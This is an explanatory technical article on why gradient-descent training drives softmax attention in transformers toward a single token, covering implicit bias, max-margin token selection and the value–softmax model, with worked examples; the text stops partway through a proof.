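# Why gradient descent drives softmax attention toward a single token

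## What does it mean to say that training prefers sparse attention?

A transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, uses attention to carry information from one part of a text to another. The text enters the network as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector, or list of numbers. An attention head gives every token in the sequence a weight and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. Each layer has several heads side by side. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer with eight heads per layer, each averaging vectors of 64 numbers.

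In trained networks, many attention heads put nearly all their weight on one token, though they could spread it over hundreds. Sometimes the task requires this. But gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, may also drive attention toward a single token when a more even spread would work just as well. "Prefers" is shorthand for this second possibility.

### One head in numbers

For the token at the current position, the head computes a query vector. For every token it can draw on, it computes a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the key's length, gives one real number per token, the attention logit aᵢ. The softmax function then turns the p logits into attention weights:

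sᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₚ))

The weights s₁, …, sₚ are positive and sum to one, and the head outputs s₁v₁ + … + sₚvₚ, where the v's are the value vectors.

If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head outputs (0.76, 0.33).

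The attention weights depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits doesn't change them. The ratio of any two weights is the exponential of the gap between their logits. A gap of 1 makes one weight about 2.7 times the other, and a gap of 10 makes it about 22,000 times. No finite gap makes a weight exactly zero, so softmax can approach but never reach a one-hot weight vector, which has a one in a single place and zeros elsewhere. For a head's weights to keep getting closer to one-hot, the gap between its largest logit and the others must keep growing.

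The usual measure of how evenly a head spreads its weights is their entropy, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ. With natural logarithms, three tokens give:

| Logits | Weights | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| one-hot limit | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

The exponential of the entropy measures the effective number of tokens, which is 3 in the top row, 2.3 in the next, and barely more than 1 in the third. Researchers use "sparse attention" and "low-entropy attention" more or less interchangeably for the lower rows, although softmax attention is not strictly sparse because none of its weights are exactly zero.

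### One output, many weightings

Suppose the rest of the network would do best if the head output (2, 2). Uniform weights over the values (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3) produce it. So does a one-hot weight on a first value of (2, 2), whatever the other two values are. Weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ on (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 4) also work. If all the values equal (2, 2), any weights work. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, start from the observation that many combinations of weights and values give the same output, and ask which of them training tends to produce.

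Those examples change the values along with the weights, but different weights can also give the same output when the values are fixed. If three tokens have the one-dimensional values 0, 1 and 2, then an output of 1 can come from putting all the weight on the middle token, half on each of the outer two, or a third on each of the three. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved the general version in *On Identifiability in Transformers* by counting dimensions. A weight vector has one entry per token, while the output has one entry per head dimension. Once the number of tokens exceeds the head dimension by at least two, one can change the weights, keeping them positive and summing to one, without changing the output.

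This case arises in practice with BERT, an early transformer language model whose heads have 64 dimensions and which users run on texts of up to 512 tokens. Brunner and colleagues split BERT's attention weights into a part that affects the output and a part that cancels out. The first part equalled the raw weights on sequences shorter than 64 tokens, but on longer ones its correlation with them fell as the text grew. A peak of attention on BERT's separator token, conspicuous in the middle layers, largely disappeared when they removed the part that cancels out.

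This freedom is limited when the values are fixed. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, the only way to get an output of 2 is to put all the weight on the third token. The problem is therefore quite different if training can change the values as well as the weights.

### How a training method chooses among equal solutions

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, the number that measures how badly the network is doing. Theorists mostly study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, because a differential equation is easier to analyse than a sequence of jumps. For parameters θ and loss L it is

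dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings fit the data. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach one kind of solution among those that fit equally well, even though no term in the loss favours that kind. Vardi (2022) surveys the main cases in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. The best understood is logistic regression.

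Here each example is a vector xₙ with a label yₙ of +1 or −1, and the predictor is a vector of coefficients w that classifies xₙ by the sign of w·xₙ. The loss is the sum over examples of log(1 + exp(−yₙ w·xₙ)). Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some w classifies every example correctly. Each doubling of that w lowers the loss, so no finite w minimizes it, and the coefficients grow without limit under gradient descent.

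Their direction, however, settles down. Infinitely many directions classify the data perfectly, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to one in particular, the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. They showed that

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector satisfying yₙ ŵ·xₙ ≥ 1 for every example, and the remainder ρ stays bounded for almost every data set. The reason is in the tail of the loss. Late in training, an example with score yₙ w·xₙ contributes to the gradient in proportion to roughly exp(−score), so an example with score 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with score 10. The examples nearest the boundary end up doing nearly all the steering.

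Convergence is very slow. After t steps, the loss has fallen roughly like 1/t, but the distance to the final direction has shrunk only like 1/log t. Between step one thousand and step one million, the loss drops by a factor of about a thousand while the distance halves. The outcome also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, which uses adaptive step sizes, has a different bias. Vaswani and colleagues used Adam to train the first transformer. The shape of the loss also matters. Squared error in linear regression can reach its minimum at finite coefficients, and when several sets of coefficients fit exactly, gradient descent started from zero converges to the smallest of them.

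### The value–softmax model

To ask the same question about attention, Varre and colleagues study only the part of a head that creates the ambiguity. They fix one input and consider the output for its last token. The p columns of a matrix V are the value vectors, and a vector a holds the logits. The head's output is then exactly Vσ(a), where σ is softmax.

The simplification comes next. In a transformer, V and a are not themselves parameters. The network computes them from the token vectors, using query, key and value matrices that serve every position in every text. In the value–softmax model, training can move each entry of V and each logit freely, and the loss depends only on their product:

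L(V, a) = ℓ(Vσ(a))

The model leaves out much of how real attention heads work and are trained. In a real head, changing a token's value for one position also changes what the other positions receive, and the logits and values are both computed from the same token vectors. The model also has a single fixed target instead of a data set, and no other heads or layers. Gradient flow omits step sizes and the noise of training on small batches. Varre and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumptions do not hold in general. The model keeps softmax averaging and two sets of trainable quantities that can compensate for each other. These are enough to produce ties, because one-hot weights can give any output that uniform weights can.

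How the logits move depends on how the weights respond to them. Differentiating softmax shows that raising aᵢ by a small amount raises sᵢ at the rate sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) and lowers every other weight sⱼ at the rate sᵢsⱼ. In matrix form this is the softmax Jacobian

diag(s) − ssᵀ

where diag(s) has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from before, raising the first logit by 0.1 adds about 0.022 to the first weight and takes 0.016 from the second and 0.006 from the third. Whatever one token gains, the others lose.

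Now suppose that moving the output along some fixed vector β* always lowers the loss. Call uᵢ = vᵢ·β* the value projection of token i: it measures how far that token's value vector already points in the helpful direction. Gradient flow then moves the logits according to

daᵢ/dt = γ sᵢ (uᵢ − ū), with ū = s₁u₁ + … + sₚuₚ

where γ is a positive number that shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum. In words, a token's logit rises if its value projection beats the weighted average and falls if it trails the average, at a speed proportional to the weight the token already has.

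The last factor, sᵢ, can offset the advantage of a larger projection. If the three tokens have projections of 0, 1 and 2, the weighted average is 0.42. The first logit falls at a rate of 0.28γ, while the second and third both rise at 0.14γ. The third token's projection is twice the second's, but its logit rises no faster because its weight is only 0.09. Varre and colleagues compare the equation to replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which types with above-average fitness spread at the expense of the rest. The comparison fits the term in brackets, but here the factor sᵢ gives an additional advantage to tokens that already have large weights.

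The same factor explains why concentrated attention tends to stay concentrated. When the attention weights are nearly one-hot, every entry of the Jacobian is close to zero, so the logits barely change, even if the favoured token is a poor choice. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would push softmax into regions where its gradients are very small, and they divided the dot products by the square root of the key dimension to counteract this.

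### Three reasons for sparse attention

There are at least three possible explanations for how an attention head comes to put nearly all its weight on one token, and more than one can apply to the same head. Seeing the concentrated weight is not enough to tell which ones do.

Attention may be sparse because the task requires it. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) constructs a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at one marked position and zero at all the others. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head cannot output zero by ignoring every token. It also cannot make the values of the ordinary tokens zero, because the marked position needs their content. It must therefore put its weight on the contentless token at the start of the sequence. Ran-Milo proved that any single-layer softmax model with a small enough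 worst-case error places almost all its weight on that token at every unmarked position, with probability as close to one as desired. The theorem makes no assumptions about training, so it applies to every such model regardless of how its parameters were found.

Copying is a less clear-cut case. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) generated sequences in which the next token depends on several groups of past positions. One natural solution gives each group its own head, which puts no weight on other positions. Exact copying of this kind needs an infinite logit gap, which training can only approximate. But the task also allows other ways of dividing the positions among the heads, so its requirements alone don't explain why training consistently arrived at the sparse, non-overlapping division in the main experiments.

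Alternatively, the loss may reward sparsity. For example, if the value vectors are fixed and three tokens would contribute scores of 3, 1 and 0 towards the correct answer, the head can only produce a weighted average of those scores. Uniform weights give a score of 1.33 and a logistic loss of 0.23, while putting all the weight on the first token gives a score of 3 and a loss of 0.05. Since no average exceeds its largest member, any loss that decreases with the score is lowest in the one-hot limit. Sparse attention is therefore favoured because it lowers the loss, without any need to break a tie between equally good solutions. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds its theory on this setting.

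The remaining possibility is that the optimiser converges to sparse attention even though other solutions reach an equally low loss. This is implicit bias in the strict sense, and the value–softmax model isolates it. When the values are trained too, uniform weights can drive the loss as low as one-hot weights can. Varre and colleagues nevertheless prove that, with logistic loss and a generic starting point, gradient flow converges to one-hot weights.

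We can test these explanations by looking for a solution that spreads attention evenly and has an equally low loss. If one exists, the task and the loss can't fully explain why attention becomes sparse, and changing the details of training should change the attention. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) ran this kind of experiment with single-layer transformers. They trained the models on sequences from four classes, mixing tokens that identify the class with tokens common to all four. The models differed only in whether the query and key matrices were kept separate or merged into one, and likewise for the output and value matrices, which doesn't affect what the models can compute.

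All the versions reached near-zero loss and predicted the right answer with high confidence. The version that kept all its matrices separate often did so with little attention on the informative tokens, while those with a merged output–value matrix concentrated on them. Speeding up the learning of the queries and keys made the separate version behave like the merged ones. Vashisht and Ramaswamy found a plausible cause when they froze the attention and trained only the output side. With separate matrices, placing 20 per cent of the attention on informative tokens was enough for near-zero loss, and sharpening it beyond 40 per cent brought almost no further gain.

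That is good evidence that how concentrated attention becomes depends on the path of training as well as the task. It is weaker evidence that training always pushes attention towards a single token, because attention in these experiments concentrated on a set of informative tokens, and the degree of concentration depended on the relative learning rates.

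## What happens when only the attention weights are trained?

Vashisht and Ramaswamy froze the attention weights and trained the output side. Most of the early theory of attention concerns the opposite case, in which the value vectors are fixed and only the attention weights are trained. Each token's usefulness is then fixed, and training can only change how much weight each token gets. Attention still tends to end up on a single token, but usually just because that token is more useful than the others.

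### Two tokens with fixed values

Take two tokens whose value projections u₁ and u₂ never change, and let u₁ exceed u₂ by a gap Δ. The loss is log(1 + exp(−ū)), where ū is the weighted average of the two projections. Write q for the weight on the worse token. The gradient-flow equation for the logits becomes

da₁/dt = γΔ q(1 − q) and da₂/dt = −γΔ q(1 − q), with γ = 1/(1 + exp(ū))

so the gap between the logits widens at the rate 2γΔ q(1 − q). By the softmax Jacobian, q falls by q(1 − q) for each unit that the gap widens. Multiplying the two rates gives

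dq/dt = −2γΔ q²(1 − q)²

The weight q enters twice, once through the push on the logits and once through the response of the weights to that push.

Late in training, 1 − q is close to 1 and ū is close to u₁. No weighted average can exceed u₁, so γ doesn't shrink to zero. It settles at γ∞ = 1/(1 + exp(u₁)). The equation is then roughly dq/dt = −2γ∞Δ q², which means that 1/q grows at a constant rate, and

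q ≈ 1/(2γ∞Δ t)

The losing token's weight q falls like 1/t. The logit gap is about log(1/q), so it grows like log t, and each tenfold increase in training time adds only about 2.3 to it. With value projections of 3 and 1 and equal weights at the start, γ∞ is 0.047 and q is about 5.3/t, so the losing token still has about 0.5 per cent of the weight at time 1,000 and 0.05 per cent at time 10,000.

As in the earlier example with scores of 3, 1 and 0, sparse attention lowers the loss here. If Δ is zero, the two tokens are equally good and every weighting has the same loss. The right-hand side of the equation is then zero, and the weights stay where they started. Gradient flow on the logits alone therefore has no inherent bias toward one-hot weights.

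### Token selection as a margin problem

In a real head the logits are not free numbers, because the same query and key parameters produce them for every text. Tarzanagh and colleagues gave the founding analysis of this case. Their model classifies sequences with labels Y of +1 or −1, and its output is

f(X) = vᵀXᵀ softmax(Kp)

The rows of X are the tokens and the rows of K are their keys. The fixed vector v turns each token into a single number, and training adjusts only p, which is the query. In practice, p could be a special token that a classifier adds to the text and reads its answer from, or a prompt vector tuned while the rest of the model stays fixed. Training a full key–query matrix with a fixed query vector follows the same path as training p, once the step size is rescaled.

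The score of a token is Y v·x, which is its value projection with the sign reversed for negative examples. Higher-scoring tokens lower the loss more. To put all the weight on one chosen token per sequence, p has to grow without limit in a direction that gives the chosen key a larger dot product than any of its rivals. Usually many directions do this. Tarzanagh and colleagues single one out with a problem they call ATT-SVM, after the support vector machine, a standard method for finding a maximum-margin separator. It asks for the shortest p such that

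p·(k_chosen − k_t) ≥ 1

for every other token t in every sequence. The margin here separates the chosen token from the other tokens in its own sequence, not one class of examples from the other.

Gradient descent moves p toward this direction because of the weight softmax leaves on the other tokens. If p has length R and another token's logit is mR below the chosen token's, that token keeps a weight of roughly exp(−mR). Late in training, the other tokens with the smallest m hold nearly all the remaining weight, so they dominate the gradient, much as the examples nearest the boundary do in logistic regression. The exponential in logistic regression comes from the tail of the loss, but in attention it comes from softmax, so the results hold for any smooth loss that strictly decreases with the score, including the negative of the score.

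The loss does affect which sequences training fits first. Once attention has roughly picked out the best token of a sequence, that sequence's contribution to the gradient for p is proportional to the token's score times the slope of the loss at that score. With minus the score as the loss, a sequence whose best token scores 5 contributes five times as much as one whose best token scores 1. With logistic loss, it contributes about one-eighth as much, because the loss is nearly flat at a score of 5.

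Tarzanagh and colleagues showed that the direction of the lowest-loss p of length at most R approaches the ATT-SVM direction for the highest-scoring tokens as R grows. This holds for any number of training sequences, provided each has a unique best token, but it doesn't establish that gradient descent finds this direction. For gradient descent, they assumed that all tokens except the best one in a sequence have the same score, and proved that the length of p then goes to infinity from any starting point. For a single training sequence, they also proved that the direction of p converges to the ATT-SVM direction, and they report that the restriction to one sequence can't simply be dropped.

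### How gradient descent can settle on the wrong token

Their two-dimensional example shows both the good case and the bad one with a single sequence of three tokens, whose keys are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−0.1, 1). A separate coordinate determines each token's score, so any token can have any score without its key moving.

In the first case, (−0.1, 1) has the highest score and (0, 0) and (1, 0) tie. Trajectories from different starting points all turn toward the same direction. The ATT-SVM solution is p = (−0.099, 0.990), which points from the origin toward the best token's key. With this p, the best token's logit is higher than that of (0, 0) by exactly 1 and that of (1, 0) by 1.1.

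Now let (1, 0) score better than (0, 0), though still worse than (−0.1, 1). On some trajectories, p keeps growing along the horizontal axis, towards the second-best token, and never turns towards the best one. When p is at (R, 0), the logits of the tokens at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 1) are R, 0 and −0.1R. The second-best token has nearly all the weight, the worst has about exp(−R), and the best has only about exp(−1.1R). Moving further along the axis lowers the loss by taking weight from the worst token. Turning towards the best token would lower it too, but the gradient in that direction is only about exp(−0.1R) times as strong, ignoring the sizes of the score gaps. This factor falls from 0.37 at R = 10 to 0.007 at R = 50, so p turns towards the best token less and less as it grows.

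Tarzanagh and colleagues call a token locally optimal if it scores higher than its neighbours, which are the tokens that trail it by a gap of exactly 1 in its ATT-SVM solution. In the example, the only neighbour of (1, 0) is the token at the origin. They proved that gradient descent converges to a locally optimal direction if it starts far enough from the origin and inside a narrow enough cone around that direction. This holds for any number of sequences, even if the losing scores differ.

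Whether gradient descent can settle permanently on an inferior token depends on the geometry of the keys. If the keys of a single sequence are orthogonal and equally long, the ATT-SVM solution gives every other token a logit exactly 1 below the chosen token's. All the other tokens are then its neighbours, so only the highest-scoring token can be locally optimal. The same is true of free logits, as in the value–softmax model. The risk therefore comes from shared parameters, which make the logits depend on one another, although free logits can still move very slowly away from a bad start.

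The experiments give the theory limited support. On synthetic data, attention concentrated on one token per sequence, but with a constant step size the growth of p levelled off because the gradients became so small. Tarzanagh and colleagues also trained a vision transformer from scratch for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. The model treats each image as 256 patches, which are its tokens. Its attention was spread over the patches at first, then concentrated on fewer of them as the key–query weights of the last layer grew. But this model was also learning its values, so the result can't show that selection among fixed values caused the concentration.

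### More than one sequence, and faster steps

Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, removed the restriction to a single training sequence. They kept the assumption that all tokens except the best one in a sequence score equally, but they also assumed that the starting weights are small and that tokens from different sequences are nearly orthogonal. Under these conditions, the key–query matrix W converges to the max-margin direction for the best tokens, whatever direction it starts from.

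A central step of the proof rules out the kind of trap in the planar example. It shows that whenever W, rescaled to the length of the max-margin solution, violates the margin constraint for some sequence, the weight on that sequence's best token can't be falling. The proof relies heavily on the orthogonality condition, which is demanding. In the data model that Vasudeva and colleagues use as an example, the number of dimensions the tokens need grows like the square of the total number of tokens, so ten sequences of ten tokens need on the order of 10,000 dimensions. Their theorem gives sufficient conditions, so W may still converge in direction to the max-margin solution on data that don't meet them, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

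They also obtained rates. Their main results concern normalized gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its own length so that every step covers the same distance. This undoes the slowing-down of the two-token calculation. The length of W now grows in proportion to the number of steps t, and so do the logit gaps. For sequences of T tokens, the weight on the best token is eventually at least

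1 / (1 + (T − 1) exp(−ct))

where c is a positive constant that depends on the step size, the lengths of the tokens and the difficulty of the separation. The losing weights therefore shrink exponentially instead of like 1/t. The cosine of the angle between W and the max-margin solution approaches 1 with an error of at most order t^(−3/4), a bound that tightens by a factor of about 180 between step one thousand and step one million.

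Ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size reaches the same direction under the same conditions, but it took much longer in simulations. The loss and the data determine the direction, but the time needed to reach it depends heavily on the step-size rule. When Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on pairs of sentences, normalized steps also trained it much faster than plain stochastic gradient descent, and about as fast as Adam.

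### Separate query and key matrices

Both analyses merge the query and key matrices into one matrix W, whereas transformers train them separately. Merging them doesn't change what a head can compute (as long as the separate matrices are large enough), but it does change the max-margin solution that training approaches. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (Sheen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies gradient flow on separate matrices K and Q, with fixed values and an exponential loss. At convergence the head still selects the best token in each sequence. But training K and Q separately favours a small nuclear norm of W = KQᵀ (the sum of its singular values), which tends to produce matrices of low rank, whereas training a merged matrix favours a small Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

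Suppose, for example, that W is diagonal with entries β₁ and β₂, and that the only margin constraint is 2β₁ + β₂ ≥ 1. The Frobenius norm is smallest at (0.4, 0.2), where both entries are nonzero. The nuclear norm is smallest at (0.5, 0), where the second entry is zero and W has rank one. Both solutions produce a logit gap of exactly 1 and select the same token.

Separate training has this effect because each diagonal entry of W is the product of one key parameter and one query parameter, and each parameter grows at a rate proportional to the other. An entry therefore grows faster as it gets larger, so one that receives a slightly stronger gradient becomes much larger than the others. In the merged matrix, each entry only adds up its own gradients.

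Sheen and colleagues needed strong assumptions to prove this. They assumed equal scores for the losing tokens, a small initial loss, a key dimension at least as large as the token dimension, and a rescaled W that converges to some limit. The matrices also had to start out diagonal, or aligned with a special arrangement of the data in which each query is parallel to its best token. An ordinary transformer head violates at least the condition on dimensions, since its keys have far fewer dimensions than the token vectors. The result does fit an observation they cite, that trained transformer weights tend to have low rank.

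Whether the matrices are separate or merged has a limited effect on sparsity. Separate matrices lead to a simpler rule for computing the logits, but with fixed values the attention weights become one-hot either way. Vashisht and Ramaswamy found that merging matrices changed how sharp attention became, but they were also training the output side.

### When the data call for several tokens

In language, the same context can have several continuations, whereas so far each sequence has had one best token. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, studied a single attention layer that predicts the next token. They assumed that the correct next token always appears in the input and that the fixed output layer counts attention on a token only toward predicting that same token. The loss on a sequence is then −log of the total attention weight on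 copies of the correct token.

Suppose that the input contains the tokens a, b and c and ends in c. In three quarters of the training examples the next token is a, and in the remaining quarter it is b. The average loss is

−¾ log s_a − ¼ log s_b

The token c is never correct, so its weight should go to zero. But putting all the weight on a would make the loss infinite, because log s_b would go to minus infinity. The loss is lowest when the weights on a, b and c are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. There, the logit of a stays log 3, or about 1.1, above that of b, while the logit of c keeps falling relative to both.

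Li and colleagues extended this to whole data sets by drawing a graph of tokens for each possible last token. Whenever y is the correct next token after a sequence, they draw an arrow from y to every token in that sequence. In the example, arrows run from a to b, from b to a, and from both to c. Tokens that can reach one another along the arrows, such as a and b, form a group with no strict order of priority. If the arrows lead from one group to another but not back, the first group has higher priority.

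They proved that gradient descent drives the merged key–query matrix towards

W ≈ C·W_hard + W_soft

with C growing without limit. The first part solves a max-margin problem like ATT-SVM, but one that separates groups: it requires a gap of at least 1 between a token and any lower-priority token, and a gap of exactly 0 within a group. This is what they call hard retrieval. The second part stays finite and sets the proportions within the group, such as the 0.75 and 0.25 of the example, which they call soft composition. If the data put all the tokens in a strict order, every group contains just one token and attention becomes one-hot.

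Under these assumptions the loss is convex in W, so gradient descent reaches the predicted direction from any starting point. In 100 random simulations with a six-token vocabulary, the direction of W had a correlation of about 0.987 with the predicted direction after 4,000 normalized steps. But convexity is easily lost. When Li and colleagues used a more general output layer, with squared or cross-entropy loss, gradient descent often settled on a locally optimal solution instead. With squared loss, it selected a single token per sequence.

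In this case, several tokens keep positive weight even though the values are fixed and the logits grow without limit. The number of tokens that keep weight depends on the loss, which here penalizes leaving out any token that is sometimes correct.

### Square loss and the nearest face

Suppose the head is trained with square loss, the squared distance between its output and a target vector y. As the attention weights vary, the output ranges over the convex hull of the value vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If y lies outside the hull, the head can do no better than the point in the hull nearest to y.

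In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) worked out where gradient flow takes the weights when a router uses softmax to distribute work among subnetworks called experts. For a fixed input, a weighted average of expert outputs has the same mathematical form as a weighted average of value vectors. Their equation for two experts matches the equation for q above, where the factor γΔ is the advantage of the better option.

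The smallest face of the hull containing the nearest point may be a corner, an edge, a larger face or the hull itself. Xu and colleagues proved that all the weight outside that face goes to zero if the loss ever drops below a certain barrier. Three targets for a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) show what can happen. The second and third come from their paper, and the first is another application of the theorem.

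| Target | Nearest point of the triangle | Limiting weights |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.20, −0.30) | (0, 0), a corner | 1, 0, 0 |
| (0.35, −0.20) | (0.35, 0), on an edge | 0.65, 0.35, 0 |
| (0.30, 0.25) | the target itself, inside | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 |

The barrier is there because gradient flow has other resting places. Every corner is one, because the softmax Jacobian vanishes there, and an edge can also contain a point where the forces on its two tokens balance. For the target (0.35, −0.20), the losses at the resting places are:

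- 0.04 at the best point, (0.35, 0)
- 0.1625 at the corner (0, 0)
- 0.361 at (0.775, 0.225), on the slanted edge
- 0.4625 at the corner (1, 0)
- 1.5625 at the corner (0, 1)

The barrier is the lowest of the inferior losses, 0.1625. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so once the loss is below 0.1625, the weights can only end up at the best point. Equal weights give an output of (0.33, 0.33) and a loss of 0.285, which is above the barrier. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, the loss fell below the barrier at time 5.4, and by time 2,000 the third token's weight was down to 0.0016. That weight again falls roughly as 1/t.

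Starting below the barrier guarantees the outcome, but a flow that starts above it can still reach the same outcome. Of 600 random starting points for this triangle, 130 were below the barrier, and the flows from another 448 crossed it later and approached the right edge. The remaining 22 flows had not settled by time 2,000, and 15 of those were still above the barrier. Xu and colleagues confirmed with a cube-shaped example that a flow starting exactly at an inferior resting place stays there.

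The same geometry applies to logistic loss. Logistic loss keeps decreasing as the score rises, so it has no finite target, and the best point of the hull is the one furthest in the direction that raises the score. If a single token has the largest value projection, that point is a corner, and the weights become one-hot. With square loss, the target may lie opposite an edge or inside the hull, and then two or more tokens keep nonzero weight.

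Fixed values are an idealization, but Xu and colleagues also showed that if the values learn slowly enough, the weights stay close to the path they would take with fixed values over any given stretch of time. The idealization can therefore describe part of a training run even if the run ends differently.

With fixed values, different weightings can also tie for the best output when there are more value vectors than the nearest point requires. The theorem then guarantees that the output converges to the best one, but it doesn't determine which weighting produces it. For example, with the earlier values 0, 1 and 2 and a target of 1, one-hot weights on the middle token and equal weights both reach the target. If the weights start out equal, the loss is already zero and they don't change. If they start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the output is 0.7. Integrating the gradient flow numerically shows that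 the output then rises to 1 and the weights settle at about a third on each token. Attention has become more even, although a one-hot solution was available. Varre and colleagues accordingly attribute the one-hot limit in their own model to training the values and logits jointly, and not to softmax alone.

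## Why does training weights and values together favour a single token?

Once training can change the values, no token is permanently better than another. Varre and colleagues proved that gradient flow on the logistic loss still moves all the attention weight onto one token. This happens because the two sets of parameters reinforce each other. A token with more attention weight receives larger updates to its value, and a larger value projection in turn increases its weight.

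### The feedback in two equations

The theorem concerns the value–softmax model with logistic loss on the score ū and one fixed target direction, a vector β* of length one. Gradient flow then moves every value vector along β* and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. One number per token, uᵢ, therefore captures everything that training does to the values, and the whole system reduces to

duᵢ/dt = γ sᵢ

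daᵢ/dt = γ sᵢ (uᵢ − ū), with γ = 1/(1 + exp(ū))

The second equation also described the logits when the values were fixed, but the first is new. (Varre and colleagues' main text has a stray minus sign in both equations; the signs above follow the derivation in their appendix.) The factor γ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer. It is 0.5 at a score of 0 and 0.007 at a score of 5.

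Suppose three tokens start with equal weights and value projections of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At first all three projections grow at the same rate, γ/3. But the first token's projection is above the average of 0.2, so its logit rises at 0.033γ, while the third token's logit falls equally fast. The first token soon has slightly more weight than the others, so its value projection also starts to grow faster than theirs. This puts its projection further above the average and makes its logit rise even faster.

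The changes in the logits cancel when summed over all the tokens, so the sum of the logits never changes. The changes in the value projections add up to γ, because the weights sum to one. The integral of γ over training time, written Γ, is therefore the total growth of the value projections. This cumulative polarization determines how far the feedback can go. Since γ multiplies both equations, it affects only the pace, so two runs with the same starting point and the same Γ have the same weights and value projections, however long each took.

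### A case with an exact solution

The equations have a simple solution for two tokens that start with equal weights and value projections of 1 and −1. When the first projection has grown to U, the second is −1/U, the weights are U²/(1 + U²) and 1/(1 + U²), and the score is U − 1/U. Substituting these expressions into the two equations confirms the solution.

| First projection | Second projection | Weight on first | Weight on second | Score | Loss |
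|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 3.75 | 0.02 |
| 10 | −0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.00005 |

Training the values lets the score grow without limit, so the loss goes to zero, whereas the score could never exceed 1 with the values fixed at 1 and −1. Every update also raises the second token's value projection, but that projection never gets past zero. The token loses attention weight so quickly that all its future updates add up to a finite amount. Varre and colleagues showed that, for any number of tokens, the leading projection grows without limit while each of the others stays below some fixed bound.

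In the last row, the loss is already almost zero by the time the first token has 99 per cent of the weight.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem needs two conditions on the starting point. All the logits are zero, so the weights start out equal, and no two value projections are the same. Number the tokens from the largest initial projection to the smallest, and let δ be the smallest gap between any two projections at the start. Varre and colleagues proved that under gradient flow:

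- the value projections stay in their initial order, and the weights take on the same order as soon as training starts
- the gap between any two value projections keeps growing
- the loss goes to zero
- for every token j except the first, sⱼ/s₁ ≤ 1/(1 + (δ/p)Γ)
- Γ grows like log t, so s₁ goes to 1 and all the other weights go to 0

The proof begins by getting rid of an awkward factor. Each logit moves at a speed proportional to its own weight, which makes logits hard to compare. The quantity exp(−aᵢ) doesn't have this problem. If A is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, then sᵢ = exp(aᵢ)/A, and the exponentials cancel:

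d exp(−aᵢ)/dt = −(γ/A)(uᵢ − ū)

Subtracting this equation for token i from the one for token j removes the average as well. What remains is a pair of equations in which each gap drives the other:

d[exp(−aⱼ) − exp(−aᵢ)]/dt = (γ/A)(uᵢ − uⱼ)

d(uᵢ − uⱼ)/dt = γ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The bracket in the first equation is positive exactly when token i has more weight than token j. Now multiply the two gaps together:

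Φ = (uᵢ − uⱼ)(exp(−aⱼ) − exp(−aᵢ))

By the product rule, Φ changes at the rate

dΦ/dt = (γ/A)[(uᵢ − uⱼ)² + (exp(aᵢ) − exp(aⱼ))²/exp(aᵢ + aⱼ)]

Both terms are squares divided by positive numbers, so Φ can't fall. It starts at zero because the logits are equal, and rises immediately because the value projections differ. Two tokens could change places in value or weight only if one of the two gaps passed through zero, which would make Φ zero. Since Φ can't return to zero, the order is permanent. The token with the larger value projection therefore always has more weight, so the second equation of the pair makes the gap in value projections grow.

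The next step turns a permanent lead into a growing one. Let r = sⱼ/s₁ be the weight of some trailing token relative to the leader. The equations for the logits give

dr/dt = −γ s₁ r [r(u₁ − uⱼ) + (1 − r)(u₁ − ū)]

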